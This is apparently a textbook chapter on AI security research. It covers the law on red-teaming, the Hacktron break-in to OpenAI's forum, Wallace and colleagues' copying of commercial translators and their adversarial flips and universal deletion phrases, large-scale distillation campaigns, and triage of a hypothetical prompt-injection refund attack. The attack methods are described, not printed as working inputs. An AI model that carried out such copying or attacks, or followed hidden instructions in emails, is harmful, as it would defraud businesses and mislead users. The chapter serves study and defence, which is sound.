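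Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits people from bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, and a company might argue that a model's safeguards are such a lock. Researchers asked for an exemption to study bias in generative systems, but the Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024 on the Copyright Office's advice. The Office reasoned that the obstacles researchers had described came from the companies' control of their own platforms, including their power to suspend accounts, and not from Section 1201. An older exemption for security research still exists, but it requires the operator's authorisation for tests on somebody else's server, so it gives little protection to uninvited testers.

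In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access programs or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. The Act has long lacked a defence for good-faith research, and in late 2025 ministers said they were working on one. Without such a defence, a tester's good motives may influence the decision whether to prosecute but don't make the access lawful.

EU law leaves much of this to the member states. A 2013 directive requires them to criminalise unauthorised access, except in minor cases, and the NIS2 directive of 2022 encourages them to adopt guidelines against prosecuting security researchers. Belgium went further in 2023 by protecting testers who meet conditions such as prompt reporting. Two of the shop's customers could therefore face different rules if they ran the same test from different countries.

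### The argument for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues want AI companies to remove much of this uncertainty by making two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who tests in good faith and follows its disclosure policy. It would treat the testing as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under the DMCA, and waive any terms of service that conflicted with the research. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts and would restore any it had suspended by mistake. Testers need both promises because losing access to the model can stop their research even if they are protected from lawsuits.

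They mainly argue that the current rules deter the wrong people. Criminals ignore terms of service, while honest researchers avoid work that might lose them an account, so the weaknesses that criminals exploit get less study. The evidence is fairly thin because it comes from informal discussions they had with each other and with colleagues. They accept that this sample leaves out anyone the rules had scared off altogether.

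Longpre and colleagues also cite many published attacks on commercial models and describe enforcement at OpenAI as often lax, so the rules hadn't stopped the research. The rules may have influenced what was studied, though. The same authors suggest that researchers choose tamer subjects, such as attacks that produce text, over attacks on tools. That would matter a good deal, because tools allow a chatbot to move money.

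Companies may worry that thieves would claim to be researchers to gain the protection of a safe harbour. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, not who they claimed to be. Someone who sold the stolen data or never reported the flaw would fail that test in court, and would be no better off than without a safe harbour. For the same reason, Longpre and colleagues object to policies in which Anthropic and Meta reserved sole discretion to decide who had acted in good faith. Such policies give researchers little protection because the company could withdraw it after reading an embarrassing report.

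Their reply is convincing for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less convincing for account suspensions, because a company has to decide whether to cut someone off while the queries are still arriving. If the person is asking how to make a weapon, they will already have the answer by the time anyone finds that they acted in bad faith.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell researchers from malicious users. They propose that universities or non-profit organisations vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of the API keys they hand out. Alternatively, a company could run a transparent appeals process for suspended accounts. Vetting handles the weapons case better than appeals do, but it gives up some independence because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, a company could pick a few friendly partners and exclude its critics.

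### What the vendors' promises cover

In March 2024, the vendors' safe harbours applied mainly to traditional security problems, such as unauthorised account access, and excluded jailbreaks and most other model behaviour. After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", although it was unclear exactly which activities this protected. Longpre and Appel observed in a 2025 follow-up, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, that developers often still limited their bounties to security flaws.

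In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) widened what it pays for by opening a public bounty for safety and abuse risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. The bounty covers some model behaviour, including cases where hostile text hijacks an agent, but excludes jailbreaks, for which OpenAI runs occasional private campaigns. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first accepted applicant whose single jailbreak got the model to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry.

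A company can also offer a bounty without promising not to sue. On its reporting page, OpenAI welcomes "hackers acting in good faith", but that welcome doesn't waive any legal claim. Before starting, a tester should find the waiver, check whether it covers model behaviour as well as software, and save a dated copy, because companies revise these policies.

### Hacktron and OpenAI's forum

In July 2026 three researchers from the small security company Hacktron broke into OpenAI's community forum. From there they reached the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and used one to propose a change in OpenAI's private code repository. The operation took less than 72 hours. The three, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, described it that September in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026).

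By their timeline, they had control of the forum by 06:00 UTC on 25 July and sent OpenAI a report between 08:00 and 10:00. They kept testing, and between 13:30 and 15:30 they demonstrated their access to employee accounts and the repository, added this to the report, messaged friends at OpenAI, and stopped testing. OpenAI confirmed a fix at 22:49, roughly 14 hours after the first report. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the company had narrowed the permissions on the forum's sign-in tokens and revoked the affected tokens and sessions (*3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*). Discourse, which makes and hosts the forum software, had its own fix ready on 27 July and published a warning the next day.

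CBS News and Rai describe the break-in as part of OpenAI's bug bounty programme. But when OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500 on 1 September, it said that testing against the forum was "explicitly excluded" and that the award was for the finding on OpenAI's side, not the actions against Discourse. The researchers had therefore entered through a system that OpenAI had not given them permission to attack. Since Discourse hosted the forum, OpenAI's permission alone probably wouldn't have been enough.

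They did hold back once they were inside. Pedhapati told CBS News that they could have read users' conversations with ChatGPT and reached connected email and Slack accounts. They say they chose the code proposal to prove their access without learning anything sensitive.

Even so, they went further than Longpre and colleagues' rules would allow, which require testers to respect out-of-scope systems and leave other people's data alone. The flaw could affect anyone who logged in to the forum, so the researchers could probably have demonstrated most of it with their own test account. Their last step did show that the problem reached OpenAI's private code, which a report about a help forum might not have conveyed. OpenAI confirmed the fix about seven hours after the researchers stopped, but the timeline doesn't show whether the extra evidence sped it up.

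The payment looks small next to the $100,000 that OpenAI offers for exceptional critical findings, though only part of this finding qualified. When OpenAI raised its other rates in November, it topped up awards from the previous 30 days, but Hacktron's award was older than that. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a partnership with Hacktron on 6 November. Hacktron's chief executive says its researchers will work with OpenAI's engineers on connections of this kind and get broader access to OpenAI's models (Zhang, *Partnering with OpenAI*). Few testers who go out of scope can count on such a friendly response.

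The researchers broke in through a fault in software that the forum used to process images, and the forum's sign-in tokens gave them a way into ChatGPT accounts. None of OpenAI's language models malfunctioned, so a threat model that covered only the model, its prompts and its filters would have missed both weaknesses.

However, the attackers did use a language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to find the image fault, but they couldn't exploit it with that model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 the same night, and they succeeded the next day. Pedhapati estimated that he would have needed two to three months on his own. Although this is one expert's guess about his own work, it's a good reason to revisit the attackers' budgets in a threat model whenever a stronger language model comes out. If the camping shop adds a customer forum that shares a login with its order pages, its team should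 put the forum on the diagram and limit what a forum login can open.

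## A worked case: copying and attacking commercial translation systems

Hacktron's researchers reached ChatGPT accounts through faults in the software around OpenAI's models. In 2020, Wallace and two colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, attacked translation models without breaking into anything. They sent ordinary sentences to Google, Bing and Systran and trained copies of their models on the translations that came back.

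### An attacker who sees only translations

The attacker in the paper can send a sentence and read its translation. They see no token probabilities, and they don't know the model's architecture, settings or training data. They may want to copy the model to avoid paying for the API or to open a rival service. Or they may want to make it produce particular errors, such as offensive translations that embarrass the provider.

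A competitor with such aims was plausible. Wallace and colleagues point out that in 2011 Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its search results through browser toolbars, which Microsoft denied.

They also assumed an attacker with little money. They estimated the price of the data, but not the cost of training the copies or of three specialists' time.

### Training the copies

To copy a service, Wallace and colleagues collected sentences in one language, had the service translate each one, and trained a new model on the pairs. Developers often use this method, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It is harder for an outsider, who has to guess at suitable sentences and sees only the final wording. A developer can use sentences like those the original learned from and train the copy to match the original's output probabilities.

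They judged the copies by BLEU, a standard score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine's translation matches a reference translation, which is usually a person's work:

BLEU = 100 × BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

*p*₁ is the share of the machine's words that also occur in the reference, and *p*₂, *p*₃ and *p*₄ are the same shares for sequences of two, three and four words. BP penalises translations that are shorter than the reference. If the machine's text has *c* words and the reference has *r*, BP equals e^(1 − *r*/*c*) when *c* < *r* and 1 otherwise.

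BLEU measures how much wording a translation shares with a reference, so a translation can score well even if its meaning is wrong. If a translated warning for one of the camping shop's gas stoves matches a 20-word reference exactly except for a missing "not" in the middle, it still scores about 86.

The team first practised on their own German-to-English models, so that they could vary what the copier knew. The original scored 34.6 on a test set of TED talks. A copy with the same architecture and source sentences scored 34.4. A copy with a different architecture, trained on European Parliament text with three times as much data, scored 33.8. Keeping the design and training data secret therefore gave the original very little protection. When the source sentences were the same, a copy learned faster from the original's translations than the original had from human ones, probably because machine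 translations are simpler.

For the real services, they had each company's system translate about 4.5 million English sentences into German. The last column of the table uses BLEU differently, with the original service's translation as the reference, to measure how alike the two systems are.

| Service | News test: original | News test: copy | TED talks: original | TED talks: copy | Similarity of copy to original (news) |
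|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 31.1 | 65.6 |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 32.0 | 67.7 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 31.4 | 69.0 |

Every copy came within 0.6 BLEU of its original on news and within 0.9 on the talks. The similarity scores are also high. For comparison, two models trained on identical data from different random starting points had a similarity of only 62.1 in the German-to-English rehearsal, although scores aren't strictly comparable across languages and tests.

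The team's copy of Google's Nepali-to-English service is better evidence of what a thief could gain. It scored 22.0 against Google's 22.1, while the best public system scored 15.1. For English–German, by contrast, a rival could train a decent model without copying anyone, because plenty of public translations exist.

Wallace and colleagues estimated that the English–German data could cost as little as $10. The estimate is for a copier who takes translations from a free web demonstration, at five seconds a sentence, using the cheapest rented cloud machine. The job would take 6,207 machine hours, or more than eight months on one machine, so a copier in a hurry would rent many. The estimate also depends on there being no limit on free queries, and many demonstrations had none. Through the official APIs, the same data would have cost $12,803 from Google or a $6,000 monthly subscription from Bing.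 The researchers' conclusion doesn't depend on the $10 figure, because even the API prices are small compared with the millions of dollars that a company may spend on building such a model.

This kind of copy reproduces a model's behaviour but not its weights, although other researchers have since recovered the final layer of commercial models through their APIs.

### From the copy to the original

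Someone who has trained a copy has its weights and can compute gradients. Words can't change by tiny amounts, so the attacker uses the gradient to estimate which replacement token would push the translation furthest towards a chosen error. The attacker tries the promising replacements on the copy, keeps the best one and repeats. The translation company can't see or limit this search because it runs on the attacker's own computers. Only the finished input goes to the real service, and it works there if the two models share the weakness.

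Wallace and colleagues built four kinds of attack. A targeted flip changes a few tokens so that one word in the translation becomes a different word chosen by the attacker. In one case, changing a single token in a cry for help about dangerous heat made Google translate the temperature as a mild 22°C. The second kind is nonsense that the service translates into something vulgar or threatening. The last two are universal, meaning that the same phrase works on almost any text. One garbles the translation, and the other makes the service leave out the phrase and everything after it.

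They measured flips and nonsense on 200 sentences for each service. The transfer rate is the share of successful attacks on the copy that also worked on the original.

| | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips that worked on the copy | 87.5% | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Transfer rate of flips | 22.0% | 12.0% | 23.0% |
| Nonsense that worked on the copy | 88.0% | 90.5% | 91.0% |
| Transfer rate of nonsense | 17.5% | 14.5% | 11.0% |

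For Systran, about 154 of the 200 flips worked on the copy, and about 35 of those (roughly 18% of the original 200) also worked on the real service. An attacker who needs a particular sentence to be mistranslated will usually fail, but one who can use any of several sentences needs only a handful of queries to find one that works.

The universal phrases did more damage. Bing dropped the phrase and the text that followed it in 76 of 100 trials. With the garbling phrase added, Systran's translations scored only 5.46 BLEU against its earlier translations, compared with about 60 when strings of random tokens were added instead. The team tried each phrase on only one service because of the computation and manual checking the attacks required. Once someone with the skill to find such a phrase has done so, anyone can paste it into a text.

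They also tested whether the copy was necessary. Attacks built on an ordinary model, trained on public translations, transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, about half as often as attacks built on the copy. They don't say which kind of attack they compared, but "about half" fits the 17.5% for nonsense better than the 22% for flips. The copy clearly helped, but some attacks worked without it, so a company that prevented all copying would reduce these attacks without ending them.

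### Answers that mislead a copy

The paper's defence interferes with the copy's training. Each translation that the copy learns from produces a gradient, which sets the direction in which training adjusts the copy's weights. The service can therefore misdirect the training by returning a slightly different translation whose gradient points in another direction.

Call the input *x*, the service's usual translation *y*, the alternative *ỹ* and the copy's weights θ. *L* is the training loss, which measures how badly the copy predicts a translation. The two gradients are *g* = ∇θ *L*(*x*, *y*) and *g̃* = ∇θ *L*(*x*, *ỹ*), and the service looks for the *ỹ* that minimises

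cos(*g*, *g̃*) = (*g* · *g̃*) / (‖*g*‖ ‖*g̃*‖), subject to BLEU(*ỹ*, *y*) ≥ *t*

A cosine of 1 means that both translations would push the weights in the same direction, and a cosine of 0 means that the directions are at right angles. The threshold *t*, which Wallace and colleagues set at 70, 80 or 90, keeps the alternative close to the usual wording.

The service generates 100 alternatives to its usual translation, discards those below the similarity threshold, and returns the one whose gradient points furthest from the usual translation's. It has no access to the copier's weights, so it computes the gradients on ten saved versions of a translation model instead. If no alternative is close enough in wording, or the best one would barely mislead the copy, it returns the usual translation. This happened 62% to 73% of the time, depending on the threshold.

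Honest customers get the altered translations too. For one German sentence, the usual translation was "other places in the country had similar rooms", and one alternative was "another place in the country had similar rooms". Few readers would mind that change. But the threshold is based on wording, not meaning, so the stove warning without its "not" would pass a threshold of 70 or 80 if the model generated it.

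The team tested the defence on their own German-to-English model. At one setting, it lowered the original's score by 0.8 points, from 34.6 to 33.8, and the copy's by 1.8, from 34.5 to 32.7. This is better than running a worse model, which would hurt both equally, but the copy still ended up only 1.1 points behind.

The defence also reduced the transfer of nonsense attacks, from 38% to 27% at the loosest threshold. Some transfer would probably remain under any defence, because two models trained on separate halves of the same data, without copying each other, still shared 11.5% of attacks. With that as a rough baseline, the defence removed about two-fifths of the extra transfer caused by copying at the loosest threshold, and about one-fifth at the strictest.

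These results probably overstate how well the defence works, because the copier in the test used the same type of model as the stand-ins and did not try to get around the altered answers. The defence also takes a lot of computation, since the service has to generate 100 alternatives and compute their gradients.

### Did the paper meet its own aim?

Much of what Wallace and colleagues did fits their stated aim of getting vulnerabilities patched without giving attackers instructions. They harmed no real users and deleted the copied models and the data. They made their examples "somewhat ludicrous" to avoid exposing failures that would matter in real life. They also reported the vulnerabilities to the three companies, and a demonstration on live products was harder to dismiss than one on laboratory models.

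The decision to publish these details can also be read less favourably. The paper contains inputs that worked on the live services in April 2020, including the universal phrases, and it links to the attack code. Its examples are absurd, but someone else could use the code with a sensible target. Deleting the copies also gives limited protection, because anyone could collect the data again for $10 by the paper's own estimate.

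The defence makes the service harder to copy but doesn't fix the mistranslations, so attack inputs that already work will mostly keep working. The paper doesn't mention a reply from any company, a repair, or an agreed publication date, so readers can't tell whether the weaknesses were still unfixed when the examples were published.

They defended publication by comparing their work to papers that had exposed gender bias in translation systems. Those papers brought the companies bad publicity and later led to better systems. The comparison supports the value of public pressure, but it fits the universal phrases less well, because a stranger could use a published phrase to delete the rest of a message, while an example of a biased translation gives them no similar means of attack.

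On balance, they did well at identifying vulnerabilities but only began to patch them, and they call their own defence a first step. Releasing the code was reasonable, since other researchers need it to test better defences. Publishing the working universal phrases is harder to justify, because reporting 76 deletions in 100 trials would have been enough to show the vulnerability.

### Copying on an industrial scale

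The paper's work on copying is still relevant. Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, "may have improperly distilled" its models. OpenAI repeated the accusation to a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI's letter as describing pipelines that combine copied material with synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and further training.

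Google published its own account on the date of OpenAI's letter. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed intended to reproduce the reasoning of Gemini, Google's chat model, in languages other than English. Google attributed the copying attempts it saw to private companies and researchers around the world. It had seen no direct attacks on its models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks.

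Anthropic has reported much larger numbers. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) was describing campaigns by seven laboratories based in China.

| Accused company | Anthropic's report | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
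|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | February | Not given | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | February | Not given | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | Over 150,000 |
| Alibaba | September | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | September | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
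| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |

The figure for Alibaba is more than 30 times the number of sentences Wallace and colleagues sent to each translation service, and one exchange with a chat model can contain far more text than a sentence.

However, the counts are a poor measure of how much anyone learned. Over one ten-day period, for instance, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. The figures are also hard to combine. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* describes a letter to senators in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the September report, so the totals shouldn't be added. The September report describes one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts but doesn't give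 the size of another, so the two account figures can't be reconciled either.

Anthropic's concern is partly commercial, but the company also argues that a copy acquires a model's abilities without its safeguards. It says its research found that a copy can help someone gain dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. It gives no scores or experimental details, so outsiders can't judge how large the effect is.

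### What providers do about it

Providers mostly try to detect copying by looking for patterns across accounts, because a single prompt often looks harmless. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs such as round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. Anthropic blocks suspicious requests, bans accounts and can require users to prove their identity. Bans alone have limited effect. When Anthropic closed one pool of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic soon moved to another.

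Google and Anthropic also make transcripts less useful for training a copy by showing summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. According to Anthropic, one laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way to get the full reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the laboratory used the few that succeeded in a larger campaign, so stopping nearly every attempt may not be enough when an attacker can easily make thousands.

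Altering answers has also returned as a defence. NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026) recommends that providers "subtly alter responses" for suspected copiers. A provider might vary its style, limit the depth of reasoning, or switch the account to a weaker model without saying so. Google Threat Intelligence Group also mentions defences that can "degrade student model performance" (the student is the copy), but gives no measurement of how well they work.

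The 2020 defence slightly reduced quality for all users. The newer advice confines the loss to suspected accounts, which is better for most customers but worse for anyone the provider suspects by mistake. A university researcher who runs thousands of test prompts overnight from a new account may look like a copier. If the provider silently switches her to a weaker model, she will publish results about the wrong system. Copiers may notice the switch, because the agencies say copiers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

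Bans and altered answers do little to stop a copier who buys conversations. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese company, trained on transcripts from data vendors. The transcripts came from people who had used Claude through intermediaries that logged and sold their conversations. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route harder to stop than direct querying, which makes sense because the provider sees only genuine customers asking genuine questions.

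These intermediaries also complicate Google's view that copying doesn't typically put ordinary users at risk. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and collected the answers for training. Some of those requests contained passwords, internal documents and surveillance records, which reached an American company the customers had never chosen to use.

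Strong safeguards on one model can lead copiers to switch to another. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model because those models had weaker safeguards.

### Disputes over the claims

Nearly all the published figures come from companies that sell the models and accuse rivals of copying them. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls Google's report a self-assessment and its description of copying as intellectual property theft "somewhat loaded". The accusers have also trained on other people's work. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint alongside the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors, who alleged that it had downloaded their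 books from pirate libraries. The settlement makes it harder for Anthropic to call copying "theft", though it is not evidence of whether Chinese companies copied Claude.

Anthropic also has a political interest. It used the accusations to argue for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, on the grounds that copying at this scale requires such chips. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and describes distillation as a common industry technique. Tian isn't neutral, since he is a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. He is right that the technique is common, and Anthropic agrees. Anthropic's complaint is about fraudulent accounts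 and copying without permission.

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using internet addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. This sounds like reasonable evidence, but outsiders can't inspect it. The agencies' advisory lends the accusations some support, though parts of it are imprecise. The agencies say DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the agencies date R1 to early 2025. These dates can't all be right as written, though the agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3.

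How much the copying contributed is even less certain. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, but they infer this largely from its scale and sophistication. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure its role in China's wider AI industry. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that copies don't reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

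Wallace and colleagues could measure how good their copies were because they had trained the copies themselves and tested them alongside the originals. Measuring how much copying helped the Chinese models would require training one version with the copied exchanges and another without them, and only the accused companies have the material to do that exactly. An American provider could try to approximate the comparison using its own transcripts and publish the scores.

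## Deciding whether a finding is a vulnerability and how serious it is

When Wallace and colleagues reported their attacks to Google, Bing and Systran, somebody at each company would have had to decide whether the reports described vulnerabilities, ordinary mistranslations or something in between. Security teams call this triage, and the camping shop needs to do it too. Suppose the shop launched its assistant before adding any checks on refunds, and an authorised tester reports that emails with hidden instructions led to a refund in 6 of 200 attempts.

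The shop's team first asks which policy the behaviour breaks and who it harms. It then checks whether the behaviour reproduces, which versions of the system show it, and whether it transfers to other models. Finally, it asks what the finding gives attackers that they couldn't already get. This order saves work, because nobody needs to run 200 trials of a behaviour that breaks no policy. If thieves are already collecting refunds, though, the team should switch off the refund tool before doing the triage.

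### Flaw or vulnerability

A flaw is any behaviour that breaks a stated or implied policy on safety, security or acceptable effects, whether or not an attacker is involved. A vulnerability lets somebody violate a security policy. The refund email is an easy case because it lets strangers move the shop's money, which violates the shop's policy even if nobody there wrote that policy down.

A wrong translation is harder to classify. When the translation drops the "not" from the stove warning, nobody has attacked the system, so the error is a flaw rather than a vulnerability. It becomes a vulnerability if someone can cause it at will, as with the phrase that made Bing drop the text after it. The customer is in the same danger either way, so the label is a poor guide to severity.

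How much offensive output matters depends largely on who receives it. A customer who coaxes the assistant into writing abuse that only they read has found a flaw that harms almost nobody. But if a stranger's email makes the assistant insult another customer, that is a vulnerability, because the stranger controls what the shop writes to other people.

Whether a leaked system prompt is a vulnerability depends on the deployment. Anthropic doesn't treat techniques that reveal Claude's system prompt as cybersecurity risks, and it publishes the prompts itself. The shop's prompt contains its trade discounts, so if the same model revealed that prompt, it would break the shop's confidentiality policy.

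These judgements are easier if the developer has said what the model is for. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, propose that developers record each model's intent and scope in its model card, which describes the model to users. Intent covers the model's purpose, audience and expected performance, while scope covers its valid inputs, uses and known limits. The paper defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside that intent and scope, so bias and other problems that don't fit the usual definition of a security vulnerability can count as flaws.

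They also point out that people expect learned systems to make mistakes. A vendor learns very little from one spam message that gets past its filter, and even thousands may only call for new training data. A report is valuable when it describes an easy procedure for getting past the filter. By this standard, one odd translation is an expected error, but a phrase that makes the translator delete the rest of almost any text is a flaw. Some errors are unacceptable even once, and Facebook's mistranslation of a greeting as "attack them" is probably one.

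A weakness of this approach is that the developer writes the standard. A translation company could declare safety warnings out of scope and dismiss the stove report, even if half its customers translate warnings. Cattell and colleagues propose widening the scope to include common uses that the developer hadn't foreseen, and having an independent panel settle disputes. They also warn that vendors may reject valid reports on statistical grounds that outsiders can't check, so the panel would need good access to the vendor's data. Reporters can also mislead people, by collecting enough errors to make a system look faulty when it is working within its normal error rate.

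### How often the attack works

The tester's 6 successes in 200 attempts give a rate of 3%, but another 200 attempts would probably give a different number. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show the uncertainty:

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p̂* is the observed rate (0.03), *n* is the number of attempts (200), and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%. The simpler formula in many textbooks works badly for rare events. For example, with 2 successes in 200 attempts, its lower limit falls below zero.

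An attacker who can try many times has a good chance of succeeding even at a 3% success rate. The probability that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%, so the attacker has about a 78% chance of getting at least one refund. If we replace 3% with the two ends of the Wilson interval, that chance ranges from about 50% to 96%. At £40 a refund, a 3% success rate earns the attacker £1.20 per email on average.

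This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the tester wrote ten emails and sent each one 20 times, and all six successes came from one email. That email works about 30% of the time, and the other nine may never work. Someone who picks one of the ten at random and sends it 50 times has only about a 10% chance of a refund, while someone who knows which email works is almost certain to get one. The Wilson interval would also be too narrow, because the 200 attempts tested only ten different emails.

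Independence can fail for other reasons. A model set to give its most likely answer may repeat the same refusal every time. An attacker who reads the replies can improve each attempt, which raises the chance of success. If the shop blocks a sender after five failures, an attacker with one address has about a 14% chance of success, but an attacker with many addresses can keep trying.

A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports tests by Gray Swan, a safety start-up, in which hidden instructions compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. The shop's rate of 3% per attempt is much higher, since it comes to about 37% within 15 independent attempts, though the comparison is rough because the attacks and systems differ. For chemical and biological misuse, Gray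 Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance of a break within one attempt, so readers have to check the unit even when figures come from the same organisation.

### Versions and transfer

A provider can change a hosted model without its customers noticing. Cattell and colleagues add that once the provider has repaired a hosted model, nobody outside can reproduce the problem. The tester should therefore record the date, the model's name and settings, the system prompt and the tools that were enabled. If the shop repeats the test a week later and the attack fails 50 times in a row, it still can't say that an update fixed the problem, because an attack that works 3% of the time has a 22% chance of failing 50 times in a row.

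To find out who is responsible for the weakness, the team can send the same emails to the rented model without the shop's prompt, then to models from other companies. If there is no real refund tool in these tests, the team can check whether the model tries to call one. If the attack works only with the shop's prompt, the shop probably caused the weakness. If it still works without the prompt, every business that rents that model may have the same weakness.

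These results match a distinction in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) between one installation of a vulnerable product, a vulnerability in the product itself, and the broader category to which the vulnerability belongs. The shop's assistant is an installation, the rented model is a product, and prompt injection is a category. If a test succeeds on models from several companies, changing provider may not help the shop.

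### Giving an algorithm or a model a CVE identifier

A Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier is a public catalogue number for one known vulnerability in a product. Spring and colleagues explain that the US National Vulnerability Database requires one for every entry, and that federal agencies told to patch "all known vulnerabilities" usually take that to mean those in the database. Commercial scanners also depend on CVE identifiers. A finding without one may never reach the people who maintain the affected systems.

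Spring and colleagues, who worked at CERT/CC's parent institute, used a thought experiment to explore assigning CVE identifiers to flaws in machine learning. They considered learning algorithms and trained models separately. Ordinary programming errors in machine-learning libraries such as TensorFlow already received these identifiers, so they needed no thought experiment.

MD5, a method for computing a short fingerprint of a file, is a precedent for numbering an algorithm. It has a CVE identifier because an attacker can make two different files with the same fingerprint. Under the rules in force in 2020, a shared design received a single number only if there was no secure way to use it. Crafted inputs can mislead almost any model trained by the usual methods, so one number for the training algorithm might cover nearly every language model. An administrator couldn't do much with such a number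 because there is no safer version to install. Spring and colleagues expected it to be useful for connecting the researchers who knew about these flaws with the people who ran the systems.

A trained model is like an ordinary product in that it has a supplier and sometimes a version number. If a flaw such as "version 4 of this translator deletes everything after a certain phrase" had a CVE identifier, customers could check whether they used version 4. This works well for models that people download. With a hosted service, customers often can't see the version, and someone would have to test each fine-tuned copy separately to learn whether it inherited the flaw.

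Under the 2020 rules, something also had to count as a vulnerability if the product's owner considered it one. If an outsider reported something with a negative effect, the organisation that assigned the numbers could decide whether it counted. Google could therefore have made a mistranslation a vulnerability by calling it one, while Wallace and colleagues could only have reported it and left the decision to that organisation.

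Machine-learning findings did not consistently receive CVE identifiers at first. Cattell and colleagues cite two that did, one for a Proofpoint email filter that attackers could copy and one for a language-model tool that let attackers run their own code. Researchers who fooled Cylance's malware detector got a vulnerability note from CERT/CC but no CVE identifier. Under the CVE programme's rules in force since August 2024, assigners are not to decide solely on the type of technology, and the rules mention artificial intelligence by name. In June 2025 Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract a company's data by sending a hostile email.

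The Copilot flaw is closely similar to the one in the shop's refund email case, but the shop's flaw probably wouldn't qualify for a number. Only one business runs the shop's assistant, and the fault resembles a bad configuration, which doesn't usually get one. A jailbreak that only produces forbidden text also has a weak claim, because it need not expose, alter or block access to anyone else's data.

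### Severity scores for ordinary vulnerabilities

The most familiar severity score is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The assessor rates how an attacker reaches the system, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it needs, whether a victim has to do anything, and how far it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under version 3.1, the refund email scores 5.3 (medium) because it arrives over the internet, needs no account and no action by a victim, and has a limited effect on integrity. If the assessor decides that a 3% success rate makes the attack difficult, the score falls to 3.7 (low). The amount of money at stake doesn't affect either score.

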